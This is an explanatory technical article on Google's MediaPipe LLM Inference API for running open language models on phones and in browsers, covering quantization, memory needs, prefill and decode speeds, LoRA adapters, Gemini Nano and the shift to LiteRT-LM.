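# MediaPipe LLM Inference API: running open language models on phones and in browsers

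## What Google released in March 2024 and how developers used it

The MediaPipe LLM Inference API is a Google library that runs a language model inside a mobile app or web page, on the user's phone or computer. Google released it as an experiment on 7 March 2024 for Android, iOS and web browsers. LiteRT-LM, a newer Google runtime for the same job, has since replaced it, and Google's *LLM Inference guide for Web* now lists the older library as in "maintenance-only mode".

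A language model is a program that continues text. It processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Most of that computation is multiplication by weights, which are numbers fixed by training and stored in a file. With most commercial chatbots, the company keeps this file on its servers, and the app sends the user's text there. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so an app can keep a copy and run the model on the device's own processor. This is called on-device, or local, inference. *Gemma 3 on mobile and web with Google AI Edge* (Ikonomidis, Alumbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives four reasons a developer might want it: the app works without a connection, there is no cloud bill, some features need an answer faster than a server can return one, and some data is not allowed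 to leave the device.

Language models are hard to run on phones because of their size. Google already had tools for running small models there, TensorFlow Lite since 2017 and MediaPipe since 2019. Sherwood and Lee (2024) announced the API in *Large Language Models On-Device with MediaPipe and TensorFlow Lite*, where they wrote that language models are more than a hundred times the size of the models those tools usually ran. They told Android developers to use the API only for experiments and research, and pointed them to Google's Gemini models for production apps.

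### The four launch models

At launch the API could run Google's Gemma 2B and three outside models: Phi-2 (2.7 billion weights), StableLM-3B (3 billion) and Falcon-RW-1B (1 billion). All four took text and returned text. Gemma 2B shares research and technology with Google's larger Gemini models, and Google offered a version tuned for dialogue and safety. Microsoft had not fine-tuned Phi-2 with human feedback, and presented it to researchers as an unrestricted small model for studying safety problems.

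The four items on the list were architectures. An architecture fixes which operations a model carries out, in what order, and the shape of each table of weights. The weights are the numbers in those tables, and the same code can run with any weights whose tables have the right shape. Sherwood and Lee told developers that any compatible weights would work: the original ones, such as Google's for Gemma, a version that someone else had fine-tuned (trained further on new examples), or one that the developer had fine-tuned on private data.

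### Quantization and the memory sum

Downloadable weights are commonly 16-bit numbers. Quantization stores them in fewer bits, usually 8 (int8) or 4 (int4), which introduces some rounding. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* (LiteRT is the current name of TensorFlow Lite) defines a weight's real value as a stored integer from −127 to 127 multiplied by a scale. Each channel, roughly the group of weights that feeds one output of a layer, can have its own scale.

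If the largest weight in a channel is 0.635, dividing it by 127 gives a step of 0.005. A weight of 0.302 is then 60.4 steps, so the converter stores 60, and the runtime reads this back as 60 × 0.005 = 0.300. At 4 bits, the same method leaves only the integers from −7 to 7, and the step widens to 0.635 ÷ 7, or about 0.0907. The same weight is now 3.33 steps, so the converter stores 3, and the runtime reads back 0.272. The error grows from 0.002 to 0.030, about fifteenfold.

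Separate scales matter because if a whole table shared one scale, a single weight of 6.35 anywhere in it would increase the 4-bit step to 0.907, and the example's 0.302 would round to zero.

Rounding the weights to fewer bits reduces the memory they need, which in bytes is the number of weights, or parameters, times the bits per parameter, divided by 8. Despite its name, Gemma 2B has 2,506,434,560 parameters. *Gemma* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024) lists 1,981,884,416 in the body of the model and 524,550,144 in the embedding, the table that turns each token into a list of 2,048 numbers. The embedding is so large because Gemma uses Gemini's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, which has to cover many languages.

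| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 2.51 billion | 5.01 GB | 2.51 GB | 1.25 GB |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 5.4 GB | 2.7 GB | 1.35 GB |
| StableLM-3B | 3 billion | 6 GB | 3 GB | 1.5 GB |
| Falcon-RW-1B | 1 billion | 2 GB | 1 GB | 0.5 GB |

The "int4" Gemma was a little larger than the table suggests, because Google mixed 4-bit and 8-bit weights. In *Scaling On-Device GPU Inference for Large Generative Models*, Lee, Kulik and Grundmann (2025) kept Gemma 2B's attention weights at 8 bits and put everything else at 4. (Attention is the part of the model that relates each token to the earlier ones.) Gemma 2B has about 170 million attention weights, so this mix adds about 85 MB and brings the total to 1.34 GB.

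These memory requirements largely explain the results on iPhones. Sherwood and Lee reported that the int4 Gemma was the only model they could run on iOS, which they attributed to memory constraints. They ran all the other models at 8 bits. At that precision, Gemma, Phi-2 and StableLM each need at least 2.5 GB for weights alone, and the phone's memory also has to hold the operating system and other apps.

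Falcon did not run on iOS either, although its 8-bit weights take about 1 GB, less than those of the int4 Gemma, so the explanation fits it less well. Besides the weights, the runtime holds activations, which are the intermediate results of the computation, and a KV cache, which stores results for earlier tokens so that the device need not compute them again. On the graphics processor (GPU), Falcon needed 32-bit activations, while 16 bits were enough for Gemma. Gemma 2B's cache is also unusually small, at 9,216 numbers per token, or about 24 MB for 1,280 tokens at 16 bits. Differences like these may have kept Falcon off the iPhone, but Sherwood and Lee gave no separate reason for it.

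The limit eased over time. In its May 2024 iOS instructions, Google still recommended only the 4-bit Gemma files or other converted models small enough for iOS. Google's later *LLM Inference guide for iOS* starts developers with an 8-bit version of the newer Gemma-2 2B.

### From weights to a working app

The developer first chose weights. Gemma 2B was an easy choice because its files on Kaggle, Google's site for models and datasets, needed no conversion. At launch, Google offered four of these files, one for each combination of processor (CPU or GPU) and precision (4-bit or 8-bit).

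Developers had to convert any other weights with a script in MediaPipe's Python package. They gave the script the downloaded weights and the tokenizer files (which define how text splits into tokens), and specified which of the four architectures the model used and which processor would run it. The script packed all this into a single file that only the LLM Inference API could read. Developers therefore had to choose the processor before building the app, and for browser apps it had to be the GPU because MediaPipe's web package accepted only GPU files.

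Developers then had to get the model file onto the device. Web developers hosted it alongside the page, and iOS developers added it to the app's project in Xcode, Apple's programming tool. On Android, Google had developers copy it by cable into a folder on a test phone, which was fine for experiments but impractical for distribution to the public. The demo app of March 2025 used a more realistic method, in which the user picked a model, logged in to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, accepted Google's terms of use for Gemma, and downloaded the file directly.

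Developers loaded the model with one call, giving the path to the file and a few settings, and sent a prompt with another. The library split the text into tokens itself and returned either the whole answer or a stream of pieces as the model produced them. Google's sample prompt for Android was a request for an email reminding Brett of lunch plans at noon on Saturday, and the sample answer was a short draft with a subject line and a space for the sender's name.

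The Gemma Team trained the dialogue version of Gemma on text with special markers that open and close each speaker's turn. The model can still produce coherent text without them, but the team warned that the results would very likely be worse. In Google's later web example, the developer types these markers into the prompt by hand.

### The settings

The maximum number of tokens, one of the three most important settings, limited the combined length of the prompt and the answer. The default was 512, so a 400-token prompt left 112 tokens for the answer. Raising the limit allowed longer documents but required a larger KV cache.

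The other two govern how the model picks each token. Top-k, with a default of 40, restricts the choice to the 40 most probable candidates. Temperature, with a default of 0.8, controls how strongly the choice favours the more probable ones. The model gives every candidate a score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature, then converts them to probabilities. If one token is three times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is about four times as likely at 0.8 and nearly sixteen times as likely at 0.4. Lower temperatures therefore give more predictable, less varied text. The final setting was a random seed, a number that starts the random draw. At launch Google required developers to set a seed whenever they changed top-k or temperature, a rule that its later guides omit.

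### What a LoRA adapter adds

Fine-tuning all of a model's weights produces a new file for every variant, and for Gemma 2B each file is more than a gigabyte. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze the original weights and trained a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the correction is the product of two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. For an input x, the layer then computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx.

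One attention matrix in Gemma 2B measures 2,048 by 2,048, or about 4.2 million weights. A rank-8 adapter for it has 2 × 2,048 × 8 = 32,768 weights, less than one per cent as many. Adapting every attention matrix in all 18 layers at that rank takes about 1.8 million weights, or 3.7 MB at 16 bits per weight. The reduction is greater for larger models. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each new task from 350 GB to 35 MB. In their tests on four model families, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning in quality.

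By May 2024 the API accepted adapters for Gemma 2B and Phi-2, but only on the GPU and only for attention layers. The conversion script saved the adapter in a separate file alongside the base model. A web page could load several adapters and choose one for each prompt, so a single copy of Gemma could handle both summaries and arithmetic, for example. An Android or iOS app had to choose its adapter when it loaded the model and could not switch while that model stayed loaded.

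### Gemma 3 1B, and then images and sound

Google widened the choice of models by adding its own newer ones and by building a second converter for language models written in PyTorch, the most common framework for building them. This converter handled models well beyond the original four architectures, but the resulting files ran only on phone CPUs, and Google asked in its documentation for a Linux machine with at least 64 GB of memory to do the conversion.

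Gemma 3 1B arrived in March 2025 as a 529 MB file, close to the 500 MB that a billion weights take up at 4 bits each. Ikonomidis and colleagues recommended running it on a phone with at least 4 GB of memory. Google had prepared the model with quantization-aware training, which simulates rounding during training so that the model learns weights that still work well after they are rounded. By May 2025 the list had grown to more than a dozen models. *On-device small language models with multimodality, RAG, and Function Calling* (Sherwood, Chan and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early preview of Gemma 3n, the first model on the list to accept pictures as well as text. In September, Zheng and Li (2025) announced in *Google AI Edge Gallery* that Gemma 3n could transcribe and translate speech through the API on Android and the web, in clips of up to 30 seconds. Google's iOS guide still covered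 only text prompts.

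## How Gemma runs on a phone and in a browser, and how fast

Suppose an Android app uses Gemma 2B to summarise a long email, with a prompt of 1,024 tokens and a summary of 256. The phone first processes the whole prompt, which is called prefill, and then writes the summary one token at a time, which is called decode. Both phases use the same weights, but computing power limits prefill and memory speed limits decode. Much of the design of Google's engine comes from that difference.

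### Prefill and decode

The library turns each prompt token into its list of 2,048 numbers and passes the lists through the model's 18 layers. Each layer has an attention step and then a feed-forward step, which works on each token separately. Nearly all the arithmetic in both steps is multiplication by weights. Since the phone has the whole prompt from the start, it can process all 1,024 tokens together in each layer. It then uses each weight it fetches from memory for 1,024 multiplications, so fetching is a small part of the work.

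The model generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For every new token, the phone goes through all 18 layers again, fetching every weight and using it once. The arithmetic units are idle much of the time, and speed depends on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes memory can deliver per second. *On-Device Neural Net Inference with Mobile GPUs* (2019) reports that memory bandwidth also often limited Google's GPU code on much smaller models, with typically only 20–40% of the GPU's arithmetic capacity in use.

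Lee and colleagues measured both phases on a Samsung Galaxy S24 using ML Drift, an engine they described in May 2025. It is newer than the API's engine and related to it. They ran Gemma 2B with all weights at 8 bits, and again with their mix of 8-bit and 4-bit weights.

| Weights | Prefill (tokens per second) | Decode (tokens per second) | Time for 1,024 prompt tokens | Time for 256 answer tokens | Total |
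|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1,440 | 23.1 | 0.7 s | 11.1 s | 11.8 s |
| Mixed 8/4-bit | 1,480 | 42.7 | 0.7 s | 6.0 s | 6.7 s |

The times are token counts divided by speeds and exclude model loading. Smaller weights barely affected prefill but cut the time to generate the answer by five seconds.

The decode speeds fit the memory explanation closely. Fetching the 2.51 GB of 8-bit weights 23.1 times a second requires 58 GB per second, and fetching the 1.34 GB of mixed weights 42.7 times a second requires 57 GB per second. In *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured memory bandwidth directly on a Xiaomi 15 and got 57–60 GB per second for its CPU and GPU. Lee and colleagues tested the Xiaomi 15 Pro, which has the same GPU, and their Gemma 2B results on it also work out at 57 GB per second for both sets of weights. So ML Drift was decoding about as fast as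 the memory could deliver the weights, and better kernels could hardly have sped it up. Faster decoding would take smaller weights, faster memory, or a way to get more than one token out of each pass.

On Google's Pixel 9, which has an Arm GPU, the same change of weights raised Gemma 2B's decode speed only from 11.9 to 12.2 tokens per second, but it raised the newer Gemma 2 2B's from 11.2 to 18.4. Lee and colleagues do not explain the difference. At 12.2 tokens per second, the email summary would take about 22 seconds.

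### Doing arithmetic with quantized weights

A quantized weight is a small integer, and the engine has to apply its scale before the result is usable. Sherwood and Lee described a different method for each phase in the 2024 engine. In prefill, the GPU converted the weights to floating-point numbers before multiplying. This takes time, but one conversion serves many tokens. In decode, the GPU fetched the integers and converted them inside the multiplication kernel, so that only the smaller form travelled through memory. Converting them beforehand would have meant writing out the weights at two to four times their stored size and reading them back for a single token.

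By 2025 ML Drift had a different method for prefill. One kernel quantizes the layer's inputs to 8-bit integers too, and the next multiplies integers by integers, for which many GPUs have fast instructions. If the weights are integers q₁, q₂, … with scale s, and the inputs are integers p₁, p₂, … with scale t, the output is

s × t × (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + …)

and the scales come in only once, at the end. Take weights of 0.300 and −0.100, which are 60 and −20 at a scale of 0.005, and inputs of 1.27 and 0.50, which are 127 and 50 at a scale of 0.01. The sum in brackets is 7,620 − 1,000 = 6,620, and the output is 6,620 × 0.00005 = 0.331. That is exact because these inputs happen to fall on whole steps; most inputs would add a little rounding error. In decode, ML Drift quantizes the inputs inside the multiplication kernel itself, which saves a trip to memory.

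The integer method may account for a good part of ML Drift's prefill speed. Gemma 2B needs about 4 billion operations per prompt token, a multiplication and an addition for each of the 1.98 billion weights in its body. At the 1,490 tokens per second that Lee and colleagues recorded on the Xiaomi 15 Pro, the GPU performs 5.9 trillion operations per second. Cai and colleagues reached only 4.23 trillion on the same GPU in 16-bit floating point. Their 8-bit test was slower, at 2.53 trillion, presumably because their test code did not use the special instructions.

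On the CPU, the API relied on XNNPACK, Google's library of neural-network routines, which unpacks 4-bit weights inside the processor with one extra instruction. On newer Arm chips, XNNPACK also uses an instruction that multiplies two small blocks of 8-bit integers at once, which was twice as fast as the previous method.

### Shared weights, fused kernels and the KV cache

Engines had traditionally set up prefill and decode separately, each with its own copy of the weights. For 8-bit Gemma 2B, two copies would take 5 GB, and the S24 in the example has 8 GB in total. Google's engineers made both phases share one copy of the weights and one KV cache. But each phase runs best with a different arrangement of the weights in memory, so the engineers had to write new kernels that ran well on a shared arrangement.

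The arrangement of data in memory affects speed because a GPU reads some patterns faster than others. Lee and colleagues made matrix multiplication up to 20% faster by replacing a naive layout of the weights with a better one. The best layout varies from GPU to GPU, and rewriting every kernel for every layout would be impractical. In ML Drift, a programmer refers to a number by its place in the table, and the engine generates the code that finds it in memory. The engine generates this code once, at start-up, so the translation adds almost no overhead while the model runs.

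A layer also contains many small operations, such as adding two lists or rescaling one. If each has its own kernel, the GPU must start that kernel, read the input from memory and write the result back, and the next kernel must read it again. Fusion avoids most of this reading and writing by putting several operations into one kernel. The 2024 engine already had hand-written fused operations. ML Drift fuses many sequences automatically, such as adding a layer's input back to its output and normalising the sum. It also has some hand-written combinations, including one for the attention step that encodes each token's position and rearranges the results in memory.

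The KV cache stores the keys and values that the model computes in attention. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It scores all tokens so far by comparing their keys with the new token's query, then uses the scores to take a weighted average of the values. After prefill, the cache holds 1,024 entries per layer for the email, and each token of the summary adds one more. The GPU runtime of 2024 could not handle a growing cache, so the engine reserved the maximum size from the start (1,280 entries in Google's tests) and used an extra parameter to skip some of the unneeded calculations.

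Google's GPU code performs these multiplications as convolutions, an operation best known from image processing, using the cached keys and values as the weights. It stores them in the layout used for convolution weights, so it doesn't have to convert them at each step. Keys and values need opposite layouts because comparing a query with the keys produces one number per cached token, while averaging the values produces one number for each of the 256 positions in a value.

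### How well the speed claims hold up

ML Drift's results were not measured on the MediaPipe API. Lee and colleagues do not mention MediaPipe, and describe ML Drift as an extension of the engine in the 2019 paper. Shieh, Heo and Li (2025), in *LiteRT*, presented it as Google's latest GPU acceleration more than a year after the API came out. Wang, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *LiteRT*, report that it runs 1.4 times as fast as the older TensorFlow Lite GPU code, averaged over a broad range of models. The API's original engine was clearly similar to ML Drift. Juhyun Lee co-wrote both the API's launch post and the ML Drift paper, which describe the same cache layout and the same split between phases. But the change in prefill arithmetic alone could mean that the API was much slower in 2024 than ML Drift was in 2025.

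Sherwood and Lee offered thin evidence for their claim that the API itself had "state-of-the-art latency". They gave their test conditions (high-end devices, a 1,024-token prompt, a limit of 1,280 tokens) but showed the speeds only in graphs, and they did not name in the text any rival engine that the API had beaten.

The ML Drift paper is easier to check. Lee and colleagues found that ML Drift ran prefill 5 to 11 times as fast as open-source engines such as llama.cpp and MLC LLM on Qualcomm GPUs. The results for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B differ considerably between prefill and decode.

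| Engine and weights | GPU | Prefill (tokens per second) | Decode (tokens per second) | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML Drift, 8-bit | Arm Immortalis-G720 | 791 | 12.5 | Lee and colleagues |
| ML Drift, mixed 8/4-bit | Arm Immortalis-G720 | 850 | 21.2 | Lee and colleagues |
| MLC LLM, 4-bit | Arm Immortalis-G720 | 89.2 | 11.2 | Lee and colleagues |
| ML Drift, mixed 8/4-bit | Qualcomm Adreno 830 | 983 | 30.4 | Lee and colleagues |
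| llama.cpp, 4-bit | Qualcomm Adreno 830 | 306.6 | 25.2 | Cai and colleagues |

Lee and colleagues did not run ML Drift and MLC LLM on identical weights. On the Arm GPU, ML Drift's prefill was about nine times as fast as MLC LLM's, and quantization hardly affects that comparison. In decode, ML Drift's 8-bit version was only 12% faster, but it was at a disadvantage because it fetched far more data per token than MLC LLM. With mixed weights, ML Drift decoded nearly twice as fast as MLC LLM.

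The llama.cpp figures come from a separate study, with 256-token prompts and a newer version of the software, so they are only a rough check. By these figures, ML Drift is about three times as fast as llama.cpp at prefill on that GPU and about a fifth faster at decode. A small decode lead is expected if both engines run close to the memory limit. A phone's CPU uses the same memory, and Cai and colleagues found that llama.cpp decoded this model slightly faster on the Xiaomi 15's CPU than on its GPU.

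Tests by Meta, a competitor, are much less favorable to Google. *ExecuTorch* (Nachin, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compares Meta's runtime of the same name with LiteRT. A Google engineer said in a talk published by AI Engineer that both MediaPipe and LiteRT-LM run on LiteRT. On the CPU of a Galaxy S25 Ultra, running Llama 3.2 1B with 4-bit weights in groups of 32 that share a scale, LiteRT reached about 145 tokens per second in prefill and 32 in decode. ExecuTorch reached about 527 and 66, and llama.cpp was level with ExecuTorch.

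It is unclear why LiteRT did so badly. Google's basic multiplication routines are probably not the cause, because ExecuTorch's CPU code is also built on XNNPACK, the Google library that contains them. Qwen3 0.6B is smaller than Llama 3.2 1B and should run faster, but LiteRT decoded it at only about 12 tokens per second, while the other three engines ran it about as fast as Llama or faster. The problem therefore seems more likely to be how these models were converted for LiteRT than a limit of the runtime.

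Wang and colleagues at Google report the opposite result on the same model of phone. In their tests, LiteRT ran Google's own Gemma 3 1B faster than llama.cpp did in both phases, on both CPU and GPU. Both companies could be right if LiteRT is fast with models that Google has tuned for it and slow with some others. In that case, a developer using a different model should expect lower speeds than Google's benchmarks suggest.

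The Meta tests produced no GPU figures for LiteRT because it crashed when Nachin and colleagues tried to run language models on the GPU. Google's main claim is about GPUs, so these tests can't confirm or refute it.

Yan and Ding (2025), in *Are We There Yet?*, tested MediaPipe on a Pixel 8. They gave the models readings from the phone's sensors and asked for a structured description of where the user was and what they were doing. Gemma 2B produced no output. Gemma 2 2B gave meaningful answers but took more than 30 seconds, compared with less than 10 for cloud models. The test covered one phone and one task, and the phone results are total times without token speeds, so they can't be compared directly with Google's figures, but they do show that a model can perform much worse on a real task than a good benchmark result suggests.

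### Heat and battery

Benchmarks usually start with a cool phone, but *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested phones under sustained load. Each phone wrote the same long essay 20 times, with one second between runs, using Qwen 2.5 1.5B at 4 bits. An iPhone 16 Pro slowed from about 40 tokens per second to 24, a loss of about 40%, mostly within the first three runs. A Galaxy S24 Ultra, with its screen off and settings chosen to limit heat, slowed from 12 to about 10. The tests used MLX on the iPhone and MLC LLM on the Samsung, so they don't show how fast Google's engine runs, but an app built on that engine faces the same limits on how quickly a phone can shed heat.

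The 20 runs used 5% of the iPhone's battery and 7% of the Samsung's. At 819 tokens per essay, the iPhone result implies roughly 330,000 tokens per charge. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *An Empirical Study of On-Device Translation for Real-Time Live-Stream Chat* that the smaller Gemma 3 1B uses 0.1 joules per token, or about 650,000 tokens from a full iPhone 16 Pro Max battery. By either estimate, a 256-token summary uses less than 0.1% of the battery, so heat is the more serious problem, and only under continuous use. The choice of processor may affect heat. Park and colleagues found that two Galaxy phones went above 45°C when they ran models on the CPU alone, while iPhones that used their GPUs stayed at a stable temperature. They did not compare the CPU and GPU on the same Android phone.

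### A 7B model in the browser

In a browser, memory limits matter even before the model computes anything. Google's engine is mostly C++ compiled to WebAssembly, a low-level code that browsers run in isolation from the rest of the computer. The engine uses the graphics processor through a browser interface called WebGPU. At launch, the API could run models with up to about 3 billion weights this way. *Unlocking 7B+ language models in your browser* (Mullen, August 2024) describes how Google got Gemma 1.1 7B to run from an 8.6 GB file.

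The weights have to pass through four layers of memory on their way to the GPU:

| Layer | Limit | Google's solution |
|---|---|---|
| File reading | About 2 GB for many of the usual data objects | Stream the file in small chunks |
| JavaScript | About 16 GB per tab in Chrome | Keep only the chunks that the engine still needs |
| WebAssembly | About 4.3 GB | Load one weight buffer at a time |
| GPU memory, through WebGPU | Depends on the computer | None; this is the limit that remains |

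The WebAssembly limit was the hardest. WebAssembly addressed its memory with 32-bit integers, which limited it to 2³² bytes, or about 4.3 GB, half the size of the 8.6 GB file. But the model runs on the GPU, so the weights only pass through WebAssembly memory and don't all have to be there at once. Most of them belong to a stack of 28 similar layers, so loading one layer at a time would cut the peak for the stack 28-fold. Google went further and had the C++ code request each weight buffer (a layer contains many) only when it was ready to send it to the GPU. This reduced peak WebAssembly memory for loading the stack to less than 1% of what loading it all at once would have required.

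The browser now reads the file once from start to finish, but the engine may need the buffers in a different order. Google therefore added a temporary cache in JavaScript memory to hold chunks that arrive before the engine needs them. The cache stays empty if the orders match and would have to hold the whole file if they were exactly reversed, which would still fit within Chrome's 16 GB.

Mullen thought most modern laptops and desktops had enough GPU memory for this model. A machine with 8 GB in total could not hold it, however, which rules out many phones, including the S24. He did not report the model's speed. Lee and colleagues later ran Llama 3.1 8B, a model of about the same size, with 8-bit weights on a recent Intel laptop and got 12.3 tokens per second. They used OpenCL, an interface for ordinary programs. WebGPU can be much slower. On another Intel laptop, ML Drift took 27.9 seconds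 to generate an image through WebGPU and 13.5 seconds through OpenCL.

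## Gemini Nano and the move to LiteRT-LM

Google did not intend the experimental MediaPipe API for finished Android products. Verdict reported the day after the launch that developers could instead use the Gemini API, which runs models on Google's servers, or Gemini Nano, a small Google model that runs on the phone.

### How AICore runs Gemini Nano

Apps reach Gemini Nano through AICore, an Android system service that keeps one shared model on the phone. With the MediaPipe API, two apps that use Gemma 2B each store their own copy. In *Gemini Nano on device*, Muntenescu and Gaymond (2026) put the total size of the models that Google ships at three to four gigabytes and argued that an app would need a "killer feature" to justify a download of that size on its own.

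Google delivers the model to the phone and optimises it for the phone's hardware, so the developer never handles the weights. The app sends its request through ML Kit, Google's library of machine-learning functions for mobile apps. In 2025 ML Kit had separate interfaces for summarising, proofreading and rewriting text, and for describing images. The more general Prompt API accepts any text instruction, optionally with images, and returns text.

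AICore queues requests from all apps and serves the app on screen before those in the background. It isolates each request from the others and does not store the input or output on the device. Android counts the battery use against the app that made the request.

Google can change the model an app uses without the developer changing the app, so Google needs a way to keep results consistent. *The latest Gemini Nano with on-device ML Kit GenAI APIs* (Chang, Huang and Yan, 2025) describes a test set for each supported language. Google uses language models, statistical measures and human raters to score the model's output on these tests. If needed, Google trains a LoRA adapter for a feature, such as summarising, and ships it on top of the base model.

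Chang and colleagues reported speeds that separate the effect of a new model from that of a new phone, but they published no quality scores. Gemini Nano v2 processed text prompts at 510 tokens per second on a Pixel 9 Pro and 610 on a Pixel 10 Pro, so the newer phone added about 20%. Version 3 reached 940 on the Pixel 10 Pro, 54% faster than v2 on that phone. At these speeds, a 1,024-token prompt takes 2.0 seconds with v2 on the Pixel 9 Pro and 1.1 seconds with v3 on the Pixel 10 Pro.

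Google has published less detail about safety. Muntenescu and Gaymond mentioned safety together with privacy, but the measures they described (isolation and not storing data) protect privacy. The model has its own safety training, and AICore may do more than they described. The MediaPipe API's settings include no content filter.

| | Developer's own model (MediaPipe API, later LiteRT-LM) | Gemini Nano through AICore |
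|---|---|---|
| Who picks the model | The developer, or the user in some apps | Google |
| Where the file sits | With the app or web page | In the Android system, shared by all apps |
| Who can update it | The developer | Google |
| Filters | The model's safety training and anything the developer adds | The model's safety training and AICore protections that Google's talk left unspecified |
| Devices | High-end Android phones from about the Pixel 8 and Galaxy S23, plus iPhones and browsers with WebGPU | Phones of about the Pixel 9 and 10 generation, from Google and other makers (April 2026) |

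Google's Firebase AI Logic can run a request with Gemini Nano on phones that have it and fall back to the cloud on phones that don't. When a request runs in the cloud, the user's text leaves the phone and the feature needs an internet connection.

### A shared engine

Chrome also has Gemini Nano. Web pages call it through the browser's built-in AI interfaces, so unlike pages that use MediaPipe, they don't have to send each visitor a model file. In *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* (24 September 2025), Chen and Iyengar revealed that Google used one engine, LiteRT-LM, to run Gemini Nano and Gemma in those three products and to run open models for the MediaPipe API.

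Google described three layers of software. LiteRT, at the bottom, executes a single model. LiteRT-LM adds functions that language models need, such as managing the KV cache and tracking a conversation. The MediaPipe API sat on top and provided simple calls for Android, iOS and web developers. By then it was mostly a wrapper, which helps explain why Google could retire it.

It is less clear whether Gemini Nano on Android phones uses the same engine. Chen and Iyengar list AICore among the ways to run a model, but not among the products that LiteRT-LM powers. In a later Google post, *Blazing fast on-device GenAI with LiteRT-LM*, Zhu, Chen and Iyengar (2026) recommend AICore for "even greater performance" than LiteRT-LM gives, so at least some of the optimisation must differ.

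Google said these deployments reached "hundreds of millions of devices", without splitting the figure by product. The figure seems to count devices that the software reaches, so it is a poor measure of how many people use the model. *From 46% to 90%* (Brick, 2026) gives a much larger figure of 2.7 billion devices, but this covers all of LiteRT, which mostly runs smaller models.

To serve several features from one model, LiteRT-LM loads the base model once and gives each task a session with its own history, KV cache and, if needed, LoRA adapter. When the user moves from summarising to chat, the engine saves one session's state and restores the other's. It can also clone a session. If several requests begin with the same long instruction, the engine processes the instruction once and starts each request from a clone. A clone initially shares the original's cache, and the engine copies data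 only when a session is about to overwrite something that another session still uses, so cloning takes less than 10 milliseconds. The first public preview lacked some of these optimisations.

Even this was too large for the Pixel Watch, so Google's engineers left out the session system and built a smaller program from a few parts, including those that split text into tokens, run the model and pick the next token.

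### How Google retired the MediaPipe API

Google withdrew the old API in stages, and the dates are clearest for its replacements. Google's *LiteRT LM* project page gives 10 June 2025 as the new runtime's debut.

Google added an undated notice to its web guide recommending that developers move to LiteRT-LM's JavaScript interface. In April 2026 Brick still described that interface as "coming soon", and Google announced it on 19 May, so the notice probably dates from 19 May or later.

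The earliest dated evidence that the API was deprecated on Android and iOS comes from outside Google. On 16 April 2026, the developer riderx (2026) gave the deprecation as the reason for updating an open-source plug-in in *Migrate Android to LiteRT-LM and refresh Gemma 4 example*. Android developers had a replacement by then, but iPhone developers did not yet have a finished one. Google announced the interface for Swift, Apple's programming language, in May, along with the JavaScript one. On iPhones, the plug-in used Apple's built-in model by default.

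In December 2026, the old addresses of the API's documentation and iOS guide both showed Google's *Run LLMs on-device with LiteRT-LM*, for version 0.20.1.

Moving an existing Android app to LiteRT-LM requires a new library, new code to load the model and manage conversations, and usually a new model file. LiteRT-LM uses .litertlm files, which Brick called "effectively a replacement" for the MediaPipe API's .task files. Both formats include the tokenizer. Web developers may have less to do, since Google's last MediaPipe guide already had them download .litertlm files.

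A new model file can require every user to download a gigabyte or more, so some developers kept both engines. riderx sent .litertlm files to LiteRT-LM and kept MediaPipe for .task files. A community package for Flutter, Google's toolkit for cross-platform apps, also chooses the engine by file extension. Developers who do this have to maintain two code paths, and an automated review of riderx's code found that its MediaPipe path passed the model only the latest message of a conversation.

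### Gemma 4 on phones

Google added support for Gemma 4 to LiteRT-LM on 3 April 2026. The two versions for phones are E2B and E4B, where "E" stands for "effective". E2B has about 2 billion effective parameters but stores roughly 5 billion. Much of the difference is in extra embedding tables, one for each layer. The model looks up only a few entries in these tables for each token, so they take up storage but add little computation.

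Gemma 4 also brought the open models closer to Gemini Nano. Brick said that E2B and E4B are the base models for Gemini Nano, so developers can download weights closely related to those Google manages on Android. In April, developers could try the resulting model, Nano 4, in a preview of AICore. Fora Soft (2026), a software company, lists Nano 4 on the Pixel 11.

Google published these speeds for Gemma 4 in LiteRT-LM. The last column applies them to the email example from the previous section, with 1,024 prompt tokens and a 256-token summary.

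| Model | Device and processor | Prefill (tokens per second) | Decode (tokens per second) | Email summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Galaxy S26 Ultra, GPU | 3,808 | 52 | 5.2 s |
| E2B | Galaxy S26 Ultra, CPU | 557 | 47 | 7.3 s |
| E2B | iPhone 17 Pro, GPU | 2,878 | 56 | 4.9 s |
| E2B | Raspberry Pi 5, CPU | 133 | 8 | 40 s |
| E4B | Galaxy S26 Ultra, GPU | 1,293 | 22 | 12.4 s |

On the Samsung, the GPU is almost seven times as fast as the CPU in prefill but only about a tenth faster in decode, as one would expect if memory limits both processors during decode. On the iPhone, the GPU decodes more than twice as fast as the CPU (56 tokens per second against 25), so something else must limit the CPU there first. Browsers are still slower than native programs. On a MacBook Pro with an M4 Max chip, E2B decodes at 160 tokens per second in a native program and at up to 76 in Chrome.

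The same list supports one of Meta's less favorable results for LiteRT. Nachin and colleagues found that LiteRT decoded Qwen3 0.6B at only about 12 tokens per second on a phone's CPU. Google lists 9 tokens per second for the same model on a Vivo X300 Pro, but 33 for the larger Gemma 3 1B on an older Samsung.

### Smaller weights

On 5 June 2026, *Gemma 4 QAT models* (Lacombe and Sanseviero, 2026) announced versions of Gemma 4 made with quantization-aware training, which Google had already used for Gemma 3 1B. Google gives these approximate memory requirements for loading the weights, excluding the KV cache.

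| Format | E2B | E4B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 11.4 GB | 17.9 GB |
| 8-bit | 5.7 GB | 8.9 GB |
| 4-bit | 2.9 GB | 4.5 GB |
| Mobile | 1.1 GB | 2.5 GB |
| Mobile, text only | 0.84 GB | 2.2 GB |

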